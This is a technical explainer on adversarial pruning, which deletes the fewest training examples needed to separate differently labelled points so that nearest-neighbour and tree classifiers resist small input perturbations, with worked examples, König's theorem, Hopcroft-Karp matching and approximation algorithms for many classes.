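# Adversarial pruning: deleting training data to make nearest-neighbour and tree classifiers robust

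## Why nearby training points with different labels make classifiers fragile

Adversarial pruning prepares training data so that the resulting classifier better resists adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that receive a different label from the originals. It deletes the fewest training examples needed to leave any two examples with different labels more than a set distance apart. An ordinary classifier that predicts from nearby examples then learns from what remains. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proposed the method under this name in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, as a general defense for nearest-neighbour and tree classifiers. The name also covers methods that remove weights from a neural network while keeping it robust, which Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) survey in *Adversarial Pruning*. Both differ from filtering poisoned data, where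 the defender looks for training data that someone has tampered with.

More data normally makes a classifier better, but deleting some can improve nearest-neighbour and tree classifiers because of how they use their training data.

### Classifiers that predict from nearby examples

A classifier takes an input, a list of d numbers called features, and returns a label. A neural network reduces its training data to a fixed set of parameters. Non-parametric classifiers instead predict from the training examples near the input. People mostly use them on dense data with few features.

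The k-nearest-neighbour rule (k-NN) returns the most common label among the k training examples closest to the input. With k = 1, it returns the label of the closest example. A kernel classifier gives every training example a vote, with a weight that falls with distance at a rate set by the bandwidth. A histogram classifier divides d-dimensional space into cubes and keeps splitting any cube that holds too many examples into 2^d smaller ones. It predicts the majority label in the cube that contains the input.

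Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, write all of these classifiers as one formula. Each training example i has a label yᵢ, either +1 or −1, and for an input x it has a weight wᵢ(x) between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, and the classifier returns +1 if the sum of wᵢ(x)·yᵢ is positive and −1 otherwise. For k-NN, the weight is 1/k for the k closest examples and 0 for the rest. The weights may depend on where the training examples lie but not on their labels.

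That last condition excludes the usual decision tree, which looks at the labels during training. A tree is a series of threshold tests on single features ("is feature 3 above 0.4?") that ends in a leaf with a label. Each leaf corresponds to a box in the input space, so the prediction still comes from the few training examples in the same box as the input. A random forest grows many trees, each on a random resample of the data with a random choice of features at each split, and takes a majority vote. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (Wyner, Olson and colleagues, 2015) points out that popular implementations grow every tree to its full depth, so the forest almost certainly reproduces every label in the training set, including the wrong ones.

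### The attack and how to measure it

*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) assumes an attacker who knows the type of classifier, all of its parameters and the whole training set, but cannot change the training. The attacker can only alter a test input, by at most r, in the hope that the classifier will label it differently. In the paper's example, a self-driving car mistakes a slightly defaced stop sign for a yield sign.

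"At most r" requires a norm, which is a way to measure the size of a change. Two norms are common in this literature. The Euclidean norm is straight-line length, and the maximum-coordinate norm (written ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single feature. For example, an attacker who shifts each of 25 features by 0.1 makes a change of size 0.1 in the maximum-coordinate norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. Wang and colleagues prove their theorems for Euclidean distance, while Yang and colleagues scale every feature to run from 0 to 1 and use the maximum-coordinate norm in their experiments, so radii from the two papers are not directly comparable.

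The robustness radius of a classifier at an input is the size of the smallest change that gives the input a different label. Only a classifier that always returns the same label can have a large robustness radius everywhere, because any other classifier has inputs right next to its decision boundary. The usual measure therefore covers only inputs that actually occur. Robust accuracy at radius r (many papers call it astuteness) is the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly and that keep that label under every change of size up to r. At r = 0 this is plain accuracy. For larger r it is harder to measure, because one failed attack doesn't show that every other attack would fail. An exact figure requires a method that certifies that no change of size up to r alters the label.

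One more definition describes the data instead of the classifier. Data are r-separated if any two differently labelled points are more than 2r apart. Why 2r? Each point needs a ball of radius r around it in which the label stays constant, and if two balls with different labels overlapped, an input in the overlap would need both labels at once. (Wang and colleagues use the word for points more than r apart, so their r is twice the one used here.)

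### One wrong label among eight

Suppose that inputs have a single feature and are spread evenly over two intervals, with class A between 0 and 0.4 and class B between 0.6 and 1. The training set has four examples of A, at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35, and four of B, at 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The closest pair with different labels is 0.30 apart, so the training data are r-separated for any r below 0.15. The 1-NN rule puts its boundary at 0.5 and classifies every input correctly. An attacker with a budget of r = 0.1 cannot push any input across the boundary, so robust accuracy at that radius is 100%.

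Now suppose someone mislabels the example at 0.15 as B. The 1-NN rule then returns B for every input between 0.10 and 0.20, because those inputs are closer to 0.15 than to any other training example. These inputs are misclassified, and they make up an eighth of all inputs, so accuracy drops to 87.5%. An attacker who can move inputs by up to 0.1 can also push A inputs on either side into this range. An input at 0.22, for example, used to have a robustness radius of 0.28 and now has one of 0.02. Robust accuracy at radius 0.1 falls by 37.5 points to 62.5%, three times the drop in accuracy.

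An island can come from a mislabelled example or from real overlap between the classes, where the features do not determine the label. One of the datasets in Wang and colleagues' experiments asks whether an abalone is older than 10.5 years, given seven physical measurements. Two abalone of nearly the same size can easily fall on different sides of that threshold, even when both are labelled correctly. Such overlap is more common in some kinds of data than in others. *Adversarial Robustness for Non-Parametric Classifiers*, a blog post from the machine-learning group at the University of California, San Diego, describes many image and audio datasets as separated, and datasets with artificially extracted features as often not separated. Nearest neighbours and forests tend to do well on datasets of the second kind.

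### More data makes the islands smaller and closer

A larger training set partly solves this problem for accuracy but makes it worse for robustness. Wang and colleagues proved a theorem to that effect about the robustness of k-NN.

Let η(x) be the probability that an example at x has label 1 rather than 0. The theorem applies to a point x where data occur if the inputs have a probability density (so they do not pile up on single points), η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, and η is continuous around x. Then for any fixed k, the robustness radius of k-NN at x converges in probability to zero as the training set grows. This means that for any distance, however small, enough training data makes it very likely that some input within that distance of x has a different predicted label from x.

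The proof starts with a ball of radius ε around x that contains m small, disjoint balls. With enough training data, each small ball contains at least k examples, so the k nearest neighbours of its centre all lie within it. The labels around one centre are therefore independent of those around another. At each centre there is some chance, perhaps very small, that all k neighbours have label 1, and some chance that all have label 0. Since m can be as large as needed, both cases will almost surely occur somewhere in the larger ball. The classifier then makes opposite predictions for two inputs within ε of x, and one of those predictions must differ from the prediction at x.

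Raising k slows this down but doesn't stop it. Suppose that one label in ten is wrong and k = 5. The attacker needs at least three wrong neighbours out of five to flip the vote. The chance of this at a given centre is 0.86%, so about 350 small balls give a 95% chance of finding such a centre. Finding a centre where all five neighbours are wrong would take about 300,000 balls for the same 95% chance, because the probability at each centre is only 1 in 100,000.

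Accuracy behaves quite differently. Think of 1-NN on a line with one label in ten wrong. With 100 training examples over a unit length, the islands are about 0.1 apart on average; with 10,000 they are about 0.001 apart. They cover roughly a tenth of the line in both cases. The exact limit is an old result, which Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, quote: the error rate of 1-NN tends to the average of 2η(x)(1 − η(x)). With 10% label noise that comes to 18%, against 10% for the best possible classifier. With 1% noise it is about 2%. So a 1-NN classifier can be 98% accurate on a huge dataset and have a robustness radius of practically zero at almost every input. (Wang and colleagues give the limiting accuracy as 1 − 2R(1 − R), where R is the lowest possible error rate. That is exact if the noise is equally strong everywhere, and otherwise a lower bound.)

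The theorem does not cover regions where η is exactly 0 or 1, where examples with different labels never mix. Wang and colleagues also show that k-NN becomes robust in these regions away from the class boundary, so the fragility comes from the mixing of labels.

Wang and colleagues show that the robustness of k-NN approaches that of the most accurate possible classifier if k is of the order of √(dn log n), for n training examples with d features. With 10 features and 10,000 examples, that expression is about 960, ignoring constant factors, and they consider so large a k impractical. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) shows that k can grow more slowly for a related goal, in which inputs far from the other class get larger safe regions. For that goal, any k that grows faster than log n is enough, provided k/n approaches zero, and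 the paper gives a distribution on which k of order log n or less fails. These growth rates don't determine which k to use on 10,000 examples.

Other classifiers that fit every training label have the same weakness. Belkin and colleagues describe a small "basin of attraction" around each wrongly labelled training example. They show that if there is some label noise everywhere, such a classifier's misclassified inputs end up arbitrarily close to every point as the training set grows, even if its accuracy approaches the best possible. Wyner and colleagues credit part of random forests' success to the fact that a noisy example affects only a tiny region, which averaging over trees shrinks further. This helps accuracy on random test inputs, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and needs only a tiny misclassified region nearby.

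*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) gives a training set size that is enough to make any classifier fragile if it reproduces all its training labels. Let N be the smallest number of balls of radius r/2 that cover the region where data occur, and let p be the share of flipped labels. Once the training set has (8N/p)·log(2N/δ) examples, then with probability 1 − δ at least a quarter of all inputs are either misclassified or within r of an input with the wrong label. For two features between 0 and 1, r = 0.1 in maximum-coordinate distance, 10% noise and δ = 0.05, N is 100 and the bound is about 66,000 examples, which is realistic. For MNIST, a set of handwritten-digit images with 784 pixels each, and r = 0.2, the bound is roughly 10^784.

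So the bound doesn't explain why label noise hurts robustness on MNIST, where experiments already show the effect with 50,000 images. Paleka and Sanyal also prove that the bound can't be improved much without further assumptions, because in high dimensions training points can lie so far apart that some classifier fits all the noisy labels and stays robust almost everywhere. The argument from islands is most convincing for dense data with few features, which is where people use these classifiers most.

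### Why retraining on adversarial examples does not carry over

Adversarial training is a standard defense for neural networks. It searches for changes to training examples that make the network misclassify them, then adjusts the network until it classifies the altered copies correctly. The search uses the gradient of the network's output, and the adjustment minimises a training loss. The output of 1-NN or a decision tree is constant within each region of space, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives no direction to search in. Nearest neighbours also has no training loss to minimise.

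Adversarial training can be adapted to 1-NN without a gradient, since there are other ways to search for adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues attack each training example, add the altered copy to the training set with the original's label, and run 1-NN on the enlarged set. This puts even more differently labelled points next to each other. In the example with eight points, suppose every training example within 0.1 of a boundary gets a copy placed 0.01 beyond that boundary. The A examples at 0.05 and 0.25 get copies at 0.11 and 0.19, and the mislabelled example at 0.15 gets one at 0.21, with its wrong label. The single island is replaced by two, from 0.13 to 0.17 and from 0.20 to 0.23. Accuracy rises slightly, to about 91%, but robust accuracy at radius 0.1 stays at 62.5%.

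Unlike 1-NN, a neural network can avoid learning a bad label. Paleka and Sanyal cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which adversarially trained networks did not memorise the noisy labels. The 1-NN rule always gives a training example its own label, so the only way to make it ignore a bad example is to remove or relabel that example. Yang and colleagues also found that, on real data, retraining usually made nearest-neighbour classifiers less robust.

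In the toy case with r = 0.1, deleting the mislabelled example at 0.15 removes the island and restores robust accuracy to 100%. That example conflicts with the three A examples at 0.05, 0.25 and 0.35, since all three lie within 2r = 0.2 of it. Deleting either those three or the mislabelled example would remove the conflicts. The pruning rule makes the smaller deletion, so it needs no information about which label is wrong. On real data, conflicts overlap and chain together, and one can no longer find the smallest deletion by inspection.

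## Finding the smallest set of points to delete

Yang and colleagues define the deletion problem as finding, for any training set and radius r, the largest subset in which differently labelled examples are more than 2r apart. Smaller subsets can also be r-separated (a single example always is), but keeping the largest one is meant to protect accuracy. The solution depends on the examples, their labels, r and the choice of distance, but not on the classifier, so the same pruned set can be used for nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests.

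The paper's definition requires a distance of "at least 2r", but its algorithm also breaks up pairs exactly 2r apart. (The UCSD ML blog post has "at least r" in its definition, but its algorithm also uses 2r.) The algorithm's stricter rule matches this report's definition of r-separated data.

Pruning also needs a distance that separates near inputs from far ones, and this can fail when all features are binary. In the maximum-coordinate norm, any two different binary inputs are exactly 1 apart. Only identical inputs with different labels therefore conflict when r is below 0.5, and every pair with different labels conflicts when r is 0.5 or more. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues first convert binary features with a method such as principal component analysis, which replaces them with weighted sums of the original features.

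### The conflict graph

Trying every subset is infeasible, since even 300 examples have about 10^90 subsets. Yang and colleagues turn the task into a graph problem for which good algorithms have existed for decades.

The conflict graph has one vertex for each training example and an edge between any two differently labelled examples at distance 2r or less. The examples that remain after pruning are r-separated exactly when no edge joins two of them, so the deleted set must contain at least one end of every edge. Such a set is called a vertex cover, and the smallest set of examples to delete is a minimum vertex cover of the conflict graph.

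For graphs in general, this problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. Two classes make it much easier. Every edge then joins an example of one class to an example of the other, and a graph whose vertices split into two sides like this is bipartite. (With three or more classes the graph is generally not bipartite, and exact pruning is NP-hard again.)

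### Six points on a line

Take r = 1 and six training examples with a single feature. Three have the label plus, at 0, 1.5 and 4.5, and three have the label minus, at 3, 6 and 7.5. A plus and a minus conflict if they are at most 2 apart. The conflicting pairs are 1.5 and 3, 3 and 4.5, and 4.5 and 6. The conflict graph is therefore a path through 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6, while 0 and 7.5 have no conflicts.

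One deletion can't be enough, because the edge from 1.5 to 3 and the edge from 4.5 to 6 have no point in common. Two deletions are enough if they take one end of each of those edges and also break the edge in the middle. That leaves three choices:

| Deleted | Plus examples kept | Minus examples kept | 1-NN boundary | Correct and robust at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4.5 | 0, 1.5 | 6, 7.5 | 3.75 | 0, 1.5, 6, 7.5 |
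| 1.5 and 4.5 | 0 | 3, 6, 7.5 | 1.5 | 0, 3, 6, 7.5 |
| 3 and 6 | 0, 1.5, 4.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 0, 1.5, 4.5, 7.5 |

Before pruning, 1-NN has boundaries at 2.25, 3.75 and 5.25. Each of the four middle points is 0.75 from a boundary, so an attacker who can move a point by up to 1 can change the prediction for any of them. Robust accuracy on the six points is therefore 2/6. After any of the three deletions it is 4/6, and the points that are correct and robust are exactly the ones that pruning kept. No classifier could do better on these six points at this attack radius.

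However, plain accuracy on the same points drops. The undefended classifier gets all six right, as 1-NN always does on distinct training points, but the version with its boundary at 3.75 gets only four.

### König's theorem

The argument about the two edges without a common vertex extends to any matching, which is a set of edges in a graph that share no vertex. Each edge in the matching must lose at least one endpoint, and a single deletion can remove an endpoint from only one of them, so a graph with a matching of 50 edges needs at least 50 deletions.

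In some graphs, the minimum number of deletions is higher than the number of edges in the largest matching. Three examples from three classes that all conflict with each other form a triangle, which needs two deletions even though its largest matching has one edge. This can't happen with two classes, because the graph is then bipartite, and by König's theorem (1931) the smallest vertex cover of a bipartite graph is the same size as its largest matching.

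The proof builds a cover from a maximum matching M, using walks through the graph that start at any plus example with no partner in M. From a plus example, a walk may follow any edge outside M to a minus example. From a minus example, it follows that example's edge in M, if there is one, back to a plus example. Let Z be the set of all examples that these walks can reach, including the starting points. The cover C consists of the plus examples outside Z and the minus examples inside Z.

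C touches every edge. An edge with neither end in C would have its plus end in Z and its minus end outside Z, which is impossible because the minus end is in Z whenever the plus end is. If the edge is outside M, the walk that reached the plus end can continue along the edge to the minus end. If the edge is in M, the plus end has a partner and so was not a starting point, which means the walk can only have reached it from that partner, the minus end.

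C is also no larger than M, because each example in C is an end of a different edge of M. Every plus example in C has a partner in M, since plus examples without one are starting points and belong to Z. Every minus example in C has a partner too. Otherwise, the walk that reached it would begin and end at examples without partners, and its edges would alternate between outside M and inside M. Swapping the two kinds of edge along that walk would give a matching with one more edge than M, but M is already as large as possible. No edge of M has both ends in C. If one did, its minus end would be in Z, and the walk could follow the edge back and put the plus end in Z as well, but the plus examples in C are all outside Z.

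Each vertex in C therefore belongs to a different edge of M, so C has at most as many vertices as M has edges. No cover can be smaller than a matching, so the two sizes are equal and C is a minimum vertex cover.

### From a matching to a list of deletions

The proof doubles as an algorithm. For two classes, exact pruning takes four steps:

1. Compute the distance between every plus example and every minus example, and add an edge wherever it is 2r or less.
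2. Find a maximum matching.
3. Walk from the plus examples without partners as in the proof, and mark every example reached.
4. Delete the plus examples without a mark and the minus examples with one.

Yang and colleagues find the matching with the Hopcroft-Karp algorithm, published in 1973. It starts with an empty matching and enlarges it using augmenting paths. An augmenting path begins and ends at unmatched vertices, and its edges alternate between those outside the current matching and those in it. Removing the path's matched edges from the matching and adding its unmatched ones makes the matching one edge larger, as in the proof above.

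When no augmenting path is left, the matching is as large as possible. If a larger matching existed, the edges that belong to exactly one of the two matchings would form separate paths and cycles, because each vertex has at most two such edges. At least one of these paths or cycles would contain more edges from the larger matching. Edges from the two matchings alternate, so a cycle has equally many of each. The one with more edges from the larger matching would therefore be a path that begins and ends with those edges, which is an augmenting path for the original matching.

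Hopcroft-Karp works in phases that can each use several augmenting paths, whereas a simpler method would search the whole graph for one path at a time. In each phase, a breadth-first search from the plus examples without partners finds the length of the shortest augmenting paths. A depth-first search then collects paths of that length that share no vertices, until no more can be added, and the algorithm swaps along all of them at once.

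Suppose the first phase on the six points picks the edge between 3 and 4.5. Every other edge shares an endpoint with it, so none can be added. In the second phase, the search starts from the unmatched plus examples, at 0 and 1.5. It finds no path from 0, but it finds an augmenting path from 1.5 through 3 and 4.5 to 6. The swap removes the middle edge and adds the two outer ones, which gives the maximum matching of size 2. The marking step starts from the only plus example still unmatched, at 0, and goes no further because that example has no edges. The deletions are the unmarked plus examples, at 1.5 and 4.5.

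Steps 3 and 4 take time proportional to the number of vertices plus edges, O(n + m), as *A Systematic Approach to Algorithms* notes for the same construction. Existing software can do the graph part. For example, Princeton's *HopcroftKarp.java* computes both a maximum matching and a minimum vertex cover of a bipartite graph.

### What the exact solution costs

Hopcroft-Karp takes O(m√n) time on a graph with n vertices and m edges. Each phase takes O(m) time, and the shortest augmenting path gets longer after every phase. After √n phases, any remaining augmenting path therefore has at least about √n edges. The current matching can be made maximum by augmenting along paths that share no vertices, so there are at most about √n of these paths. Each further phase adds at least one edge to the matching, so about 2√n phases are enough in total.

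The matching's running time depends on m, the number of conflicts. If m grows in proportion to n, the matching takes about n^1.5 steps. Yang and colleagues report that the graph is usually quite sparse when r is small, the classes are fairly well separated and the data have many features. In their experiment with dresses and sandals from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, pruning at the smallest separation deleted one of the 12,000 examples.

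Finding the edges can then take longer than the matching. The direct method compares every plus with every minus, which takes O(n²) time. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2013) gives this bound for a graph of the same kind. With 12,000 examples in two equal classes, the method computes 36 million distances. If each example has ten conflicts on average, the graph has 60,000 edges, and m√n for the matching is about 6.6 million. With a million examples, the number of distances rises to 250 billion.

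When r is large, Hopcroft-Karp may no longer have the lowest time bound, because more pairs of examples conflict. If every plus conflicts with every minus, 12,000 examples split equally between the classes give 36 million edges, and m√n is almost 4 billion. Since m can be as large as n²/4, the bound for Hopcroft-Karp grows as n^2.5. Gottlieb and colleagues use a randomised matching algorithm that takes O(n^2.373), which is lower for such dense graphs. For 10,000 examples the two expressions differ only by a factor of about 3, so constant factors could easily decide which algorithm is faster. Yang and colleagues call Hopcroft-Karp the fastest method for maximum matching, which is too strong a claim for dense graphs.

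### Equally small deletions can give different classifiers

The three optimal deletions in the six-point example put the boundary at 3.75, 1.5 and 6, so the resulting classifiers disagree on every input between 1.5 and 6. For instance, the first and third label an input at 2 as a plus, while the second labels it as a minus. All three deletions remove the same number of points and give the same robust accuracy on the training points, so the definition by Yang and colleagues doesn't favour any of them.

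Deleting 3 and 4.5 leaves two examples of each class and a gap of 4.5 between the classes, while the other choices leave a gap of 3 and split the four remaining examples three to one. Someone who wanted a balanced classifier would probably delete 3 and 4.5.

The four-step procedure never finds that solution here. With plus as the starting side, it deletes 1.5 and 4.5, both plus. If the walks start instead from minus examples without partners, it deletes 3 and 6, both minus. Changing the order in which a program lists the classes therefore moves the boundary from 1.5 to 6.

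Among all optimal solutions, the procedure always picks the one that deletes the most examples from the side where the walks start. A minimum cover contains exactly one end of each edge in the maximum matching and nothing else, so every optimal solution keeps all the examples without partners. It must then delete those examples' conflicting neighbours, keep the neighbours' partners, and so on along the walks, so all optimal solutions make the same decisions about the examples in Z. Outside Z, the procedure deletes every plus example and keeps every minus example.

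Running the walks once from each side shows which decisions depend on this choice. If the two runs agree on an example, every optimal solution treats it the same way. If they disagree, one optimal solution deletes it and another keeps it. In the six-point example, the runs agree on 0 and 7.5 and disagree on the other four points.

An isolated wrong label usually causes no such ambiguity. In the earlier example with eight points, the mislabelled example at 0.15 conflicts with three correctly labelled ones. A matching can pair it with only one of them, leaving the other two unmatched. Every optimal solution keeps those two, so it must delete the mislabelled example. A single conflicting pair is always ambiguous, because deleting either example resolves the conflict. The smallest deletion removes a wrong label when enough correctly labelled examples surround it, but in a pair or an evenly mixed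 chain, the conflicts don't show which labels are wrong.

### How much of the data survives

With two classes, pruning never has to delete more than half of the training set. Deleting the whole smaller class removes every conflict, so the smallest deletion can't be larger than that class. The pruned set therefore has at least as many examples as the larger class, which is at least n/2.

The bound is tight, and the same argument shows what happens when r is too large. Here are the six points again, for increasing values of r:

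| r | Conflicting pairs | Smallest deletion | Optimal choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | {3, 4.5}, {1.5, 4.5} or {3, 6} |
| 1.5 | 5 | 2 | {3, 4.5} |
| 2.25 | 6 | 3 | {1.5, 3, 4.5}, {3, 4.5, 6}, all plus or all minus |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | all plus or all minus |

Raising r from 1 to 1.5 happens to remove the ambiguity, because the examples at 3 and 4.5 now have three conflicts each. At r = 2.25, two of the four optimal choices leave only one class. At r = 3, there are two optimal choices, and both leave only one class. The examples at 0 and 7.5 are still far enough apart to stay together, but keeping all of one class preserves three examples instead of two. A classifier trained on a single class is useless, even though no attack can change its prediction, because it always returns the same label.

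Real data show the same effect. Yang and colleagues used 12,000 training examples from Fashion-MNIST to train classifiers to tell T-shirts from shirts. Pruning left 11,509 examples at a separation parameter of 0.1 and 7,348 at 0.3. At 0.5 it left 6,000, the minimum the bound allows, and the test accuracy of 1-NN was 49.5%. They report no robustness figures for 1-NN at 0.5 on three of their nine datasets. They say such gaps occur when the pruned set is very unbalanced or has only one label left.

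The parameter in those experiments probably isn't r as defined here. All features run from 0 to 1, so no two examples can be more than 1 apart in the maximum-coordinate norm. If r were 0.5, the conflict distance 2r would be 1, so every differently labelled pair would conflict and pruning would leave a single class in every dataset. But 1-NN still predicted both labels on six of the nine datasets. The parameter may be the whole distance between differently labelled examples, in which case r is half as large.

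A class can also disappear at a modest r, and keeping half of the data doesn't protect a rare class. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transactions are fraudulent and each can be paired with a different legitimate transaction within 2r. The matching then has 100 edges, so deleting all the fraudulent transactions is an optimal solution, even though the remaining 99% of the data contains no fraud.

There may be other optimal solutions that keep some of the fraud, but the four-step procedure can miss them. If the walks start from the fraudulent side and every fraudulent transaction has a partner, the walks have no starting point, so Z is empty and the procedure deletes the whole class. Removing the plus at 0 from the six-point example shows this. The three optimal deletions stay the same, and two of them leave examples of both classes. But if the walks start from the plus side, the procedure still deletes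 1.5 and 4.5, which are now the only plus examples.

Counting the remaining examples in each class before training shows whether pruning has removed too much of a rare class. Giving examples in the rare class a larger weight can prevent some of these cases. If the graph is bipartite, a maximum-flow algorithm finds the vertex cover with the smallest total weight exactly. Adversarial pruning as Yang and colleagues define it weights every example equally.

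### The same matching in earlier work on accuracy

Gottlieb and colleagues used this graph and the same theorem in work first presented at a conference in 2010, a decade before adversarial pruning. They studied accuracy on ordinary inputs. They wanted to classify data for which only distances are available, such as strings under edit distance (the number of edits needed to turn one string into another), and to bound the error on new examples.

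Their classifier computes a number f(x) for each input x and returns its sign as the label. The function f is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning it changes by at most L for each unit of distance. The analysis counts a training example as correct only if f is at least 1 on a plus or at most −1 on a minus. Between two correct examples with different labels, f changes by at least 2, so they must be at least 2/L apart. If a plus and a minus are closer than that, at least one of them counts as an error.

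Connecting the two points in every such pair with an edge gives a bipartite graph, and the size of its minimum vertex cover is k(L), the smallest possible number of training errors. Gottlieb and colleagues find it using a maximum matching and König's theorem. With L = 1/r, the graph is the conflict graph of adversarial pruning, except for pairs exactly 2r apart. Their classifier also has a robustness guarantee as a by-product, because if f is at least 1 at a point, it can't fall to zero within a distance smaller than 1/L = r.

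They choose L by minimising a bound on the error. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the share of new examples that the classifier gets wrong is at most

k(L)/n + √( (2/n) · (D · ln(34en/D) · log₂(578n) + ln(4/δ)) ), where D = (16 · L · diam)^ddim.

Here diam is the largest distance between any two inputs, and e is the base of the natural logarithm. The exponent ddim is the doubling dimension, which is log₂ λ if any ball can be covered by at most λ balls of half its radius. For two features between 0 and 1 and maximum-coordinate distance, balls are squares and four half-size squares cover any square, so ddim is 2. A smaller L raises the first term by requiring more deletions but lowers the second by shrinking D, so the best L balances training errors against smoothness.

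The bound is far too loose to set r for a typical dataset. With those two features and L = 10, which corresponds to r = 0.1, D is 25,600. The second term alone then exceeds 1 unless the training set has at least about 20 million examples, and an error bound above 1 is uninformative.

Yang and colleagues take r from the attacker's budget, or choose it by experiment, and then solve the matching problem once. Gottlieb and colleagues have to solve it for many values of L. The cover can change only where 2/L passes the distance between some plus and some minus, which leaves up to about n² values to try. Each matching takes O(n^2.373), so the total is O(n^4.373). To save time, they try only a geometric grid of values, which reduces the number to the order of (ddim/ε) · log n and raises the bound by a factor of at most 1 + ε. They also replace the exact matching with a greedy algorithm that takes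 O(n²) and deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

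## Approximate pruning for many classes and large datasets

With three or more classes, conflicts can form triangles and other odd cycles, so König's theorem no longer applies and a maximum matching no longer leads to the smallest deletion. Fast approximation algorithms can be used instead, though they delete somewhat more points than necessary. They also help with two classes when the dataset is large.

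### Why three classes are hard

Yang and colleagues state without proof that exact pruning is NP-hard for three or more classes. For approximation algorithms they cite Gottlieb and colleagues and *A Bayes consistent 1-NN classifier* by Kontorovich and Weiss (2014), both of which treat only two classes. Kontorovich and Weiss cover the general case in *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (2014), where they build the conflict graph for any number of classes and point out that minimum vertex cover is NP-hard. That is true of graphs in general, but the conflict graphs of three classes might not include the hard cases.

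A fast exact pruning method for three classes would also solve vertex cover quickly for every graph. To prove this, take any graph and replace each edge between two vertices u and v with a path u–p–q–v through two new vertices. Label all the original vertices A, every p as B and every q as C, so that every edge joins two different labels. Covering the edge between p and q requires deleting p or q, and that one deletion covers the rest of the path only if u or v is also deleted. The smallest cover of the new graph is therefore larger than the smallest cover of the old one by one vertex per original edge. To turn the new graph into data, treat each vertex as an example and set the distance between two examples to 1 if an edge joins them and 2 otherwise, which satisfies the triangle inequality.

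Such distances rarely fit into a space with few features, so the answer could depend on the number of features. With a single feature, exact pruning is easy for any number of classes. If two kept examples conflict, some neighbouring pair of kept examples between them also conflicts, so only neighbouring pairs need checking. An algorithm can go through the examples from left to right and find the largest valid set that ends at each one by adding that example to the largest earlier set whose last member has the same label or lies more than 2r away.

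The problem becomes hard again with two features. Vertex cover stays NP-hard for graphs that can be drawn in the plane without crossings and have at most three edges at each vertex. We draw such a graph along the lines of a grid and place an even number of extra examples along each edge, spaced so that only consecutive examples conflict. We label the original vertices A and alternate B and C along the edges. Each extra pair again adds one deletion to the minimum. This construction works for Euclidean distance, and also for the maximum-coordinate norm if we turn the grid by 45 degrees. The problem stays hard with more features because every higher-dimensional space contains the plane.

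Pruning depends only on which pairs of examples conflict. For randomised classifiers, it also matters whether three examples that all conflict with one another can be altered into the same input, as *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) describes.

### Deleting both ends of a conflict

The simplest approximation is a greedy algorithm that works for any number of classes:

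1. Find two remaining examples with different labels at distance 2r or less.
2. Delete both.
3. Repeat until no such pair is left.

The greedy algorithm deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary. No two of the pairs it deletes share an example, so any valid deletion includes at least one example from each pair, and the greedy algorithm deletes both.

The result depends on the order in which the algorithm handles the conflicts. In the six-point example with r = 1, the conflicts form the path 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6. If the algorithm starts with the conflict between 3 and 4.5, it deletes those two points and stops, which is optimal. If it starts with 1.5 and 3, the conflict between 4.5 and 6 remains, so it deletes all four. Here the two extra deletions happen not to move the 1-NN boundary, which is at 3.75 in both cases.

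Deleting an arbitrary end of each conflict can remove far more examples than deleting both ends. If one mislabelled example conflicts with 100 correct ones, a rule that deletes one end of each conflict might delete all 100 correct examples, while the greedy algorithm deletes only the mislabelled example and one correct one. A second pass can often undo unnecessary deletions by restoring any deleted example that conflicts with nothing in the kept set. It would restore the correct example here, and on the path of four it always reduces the deletions to two.

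The greedy algorithm deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary, but this limit doesn't guarantee that it keeps many. For the T-shirts and shirts from Fashion-MNIST, twice the smallest deletion would leave 11,018 of the 12,000 examples at a separation of 0.1. At 0.3, it would leave 2,696, while the smallest deletion would leave 7,348. Once the smallest deletion reaches half of the data, the algorithm could delete everything and still be within the limit.

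Keeping only the largest of C classes guarantees that at least n/C examples remain, but it may delete thousands of examples because of one wrong label. Suppose there are ten classes of 1,000 examples each, and r is so large that every pair with different labels conflicts. The smallest possible deletion then removes nine classes, or 9,000 examples. The greedy algorithm may remove all 10,000, which is only 1.11 times as many but leaves nothing to train on. If greedy pruning keeps fewer examples than the largest class contains, r is probably too large for the data.

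Extra deletions never create a conflict, so any valid cover leaves r-separated data. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't require the smallest deletion. That is right about stability, but robust accuracy also requires correct labels, and a classifier with less data usually gets more of them wrong. Kontorovich and Weiss limit the effect of extra deletions for their own method, which picks the separation by minimising an error bound. With greedy deletion and an approximate search over separations, the bound is at most four times the best available. An error bound can be loose, so the factor of four doesn't predict the loss in accuracy on a particular dataset.

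### A better factor from linear programming

For a small number of classes, a linear program gives a better guarantee. It assigns each example i a number xᵢ ≥ 0, which can be thought of as the fraction of the example to delete, and minimises the sum of all xᵢ subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≥ 1 for every conflict between i and j. Allowing fractions makes the problem easy to solve.

Kashaev and Schäfer (2022) recount in *Round and Bipartize for Vertex Cover Approximation* that the linear program always has an optimal solution in which every value is 0, ½ or 1. They also quote a theorem by Nemhauser and Trotter, which implies that some smallest deletion includes every example with value 1 and none with value 0, so only the examples with value ½ remain undecided. In the eight-point example with one wrong label, the linear program gives the mislabelled example the value 1 and leaves nothing undecided.

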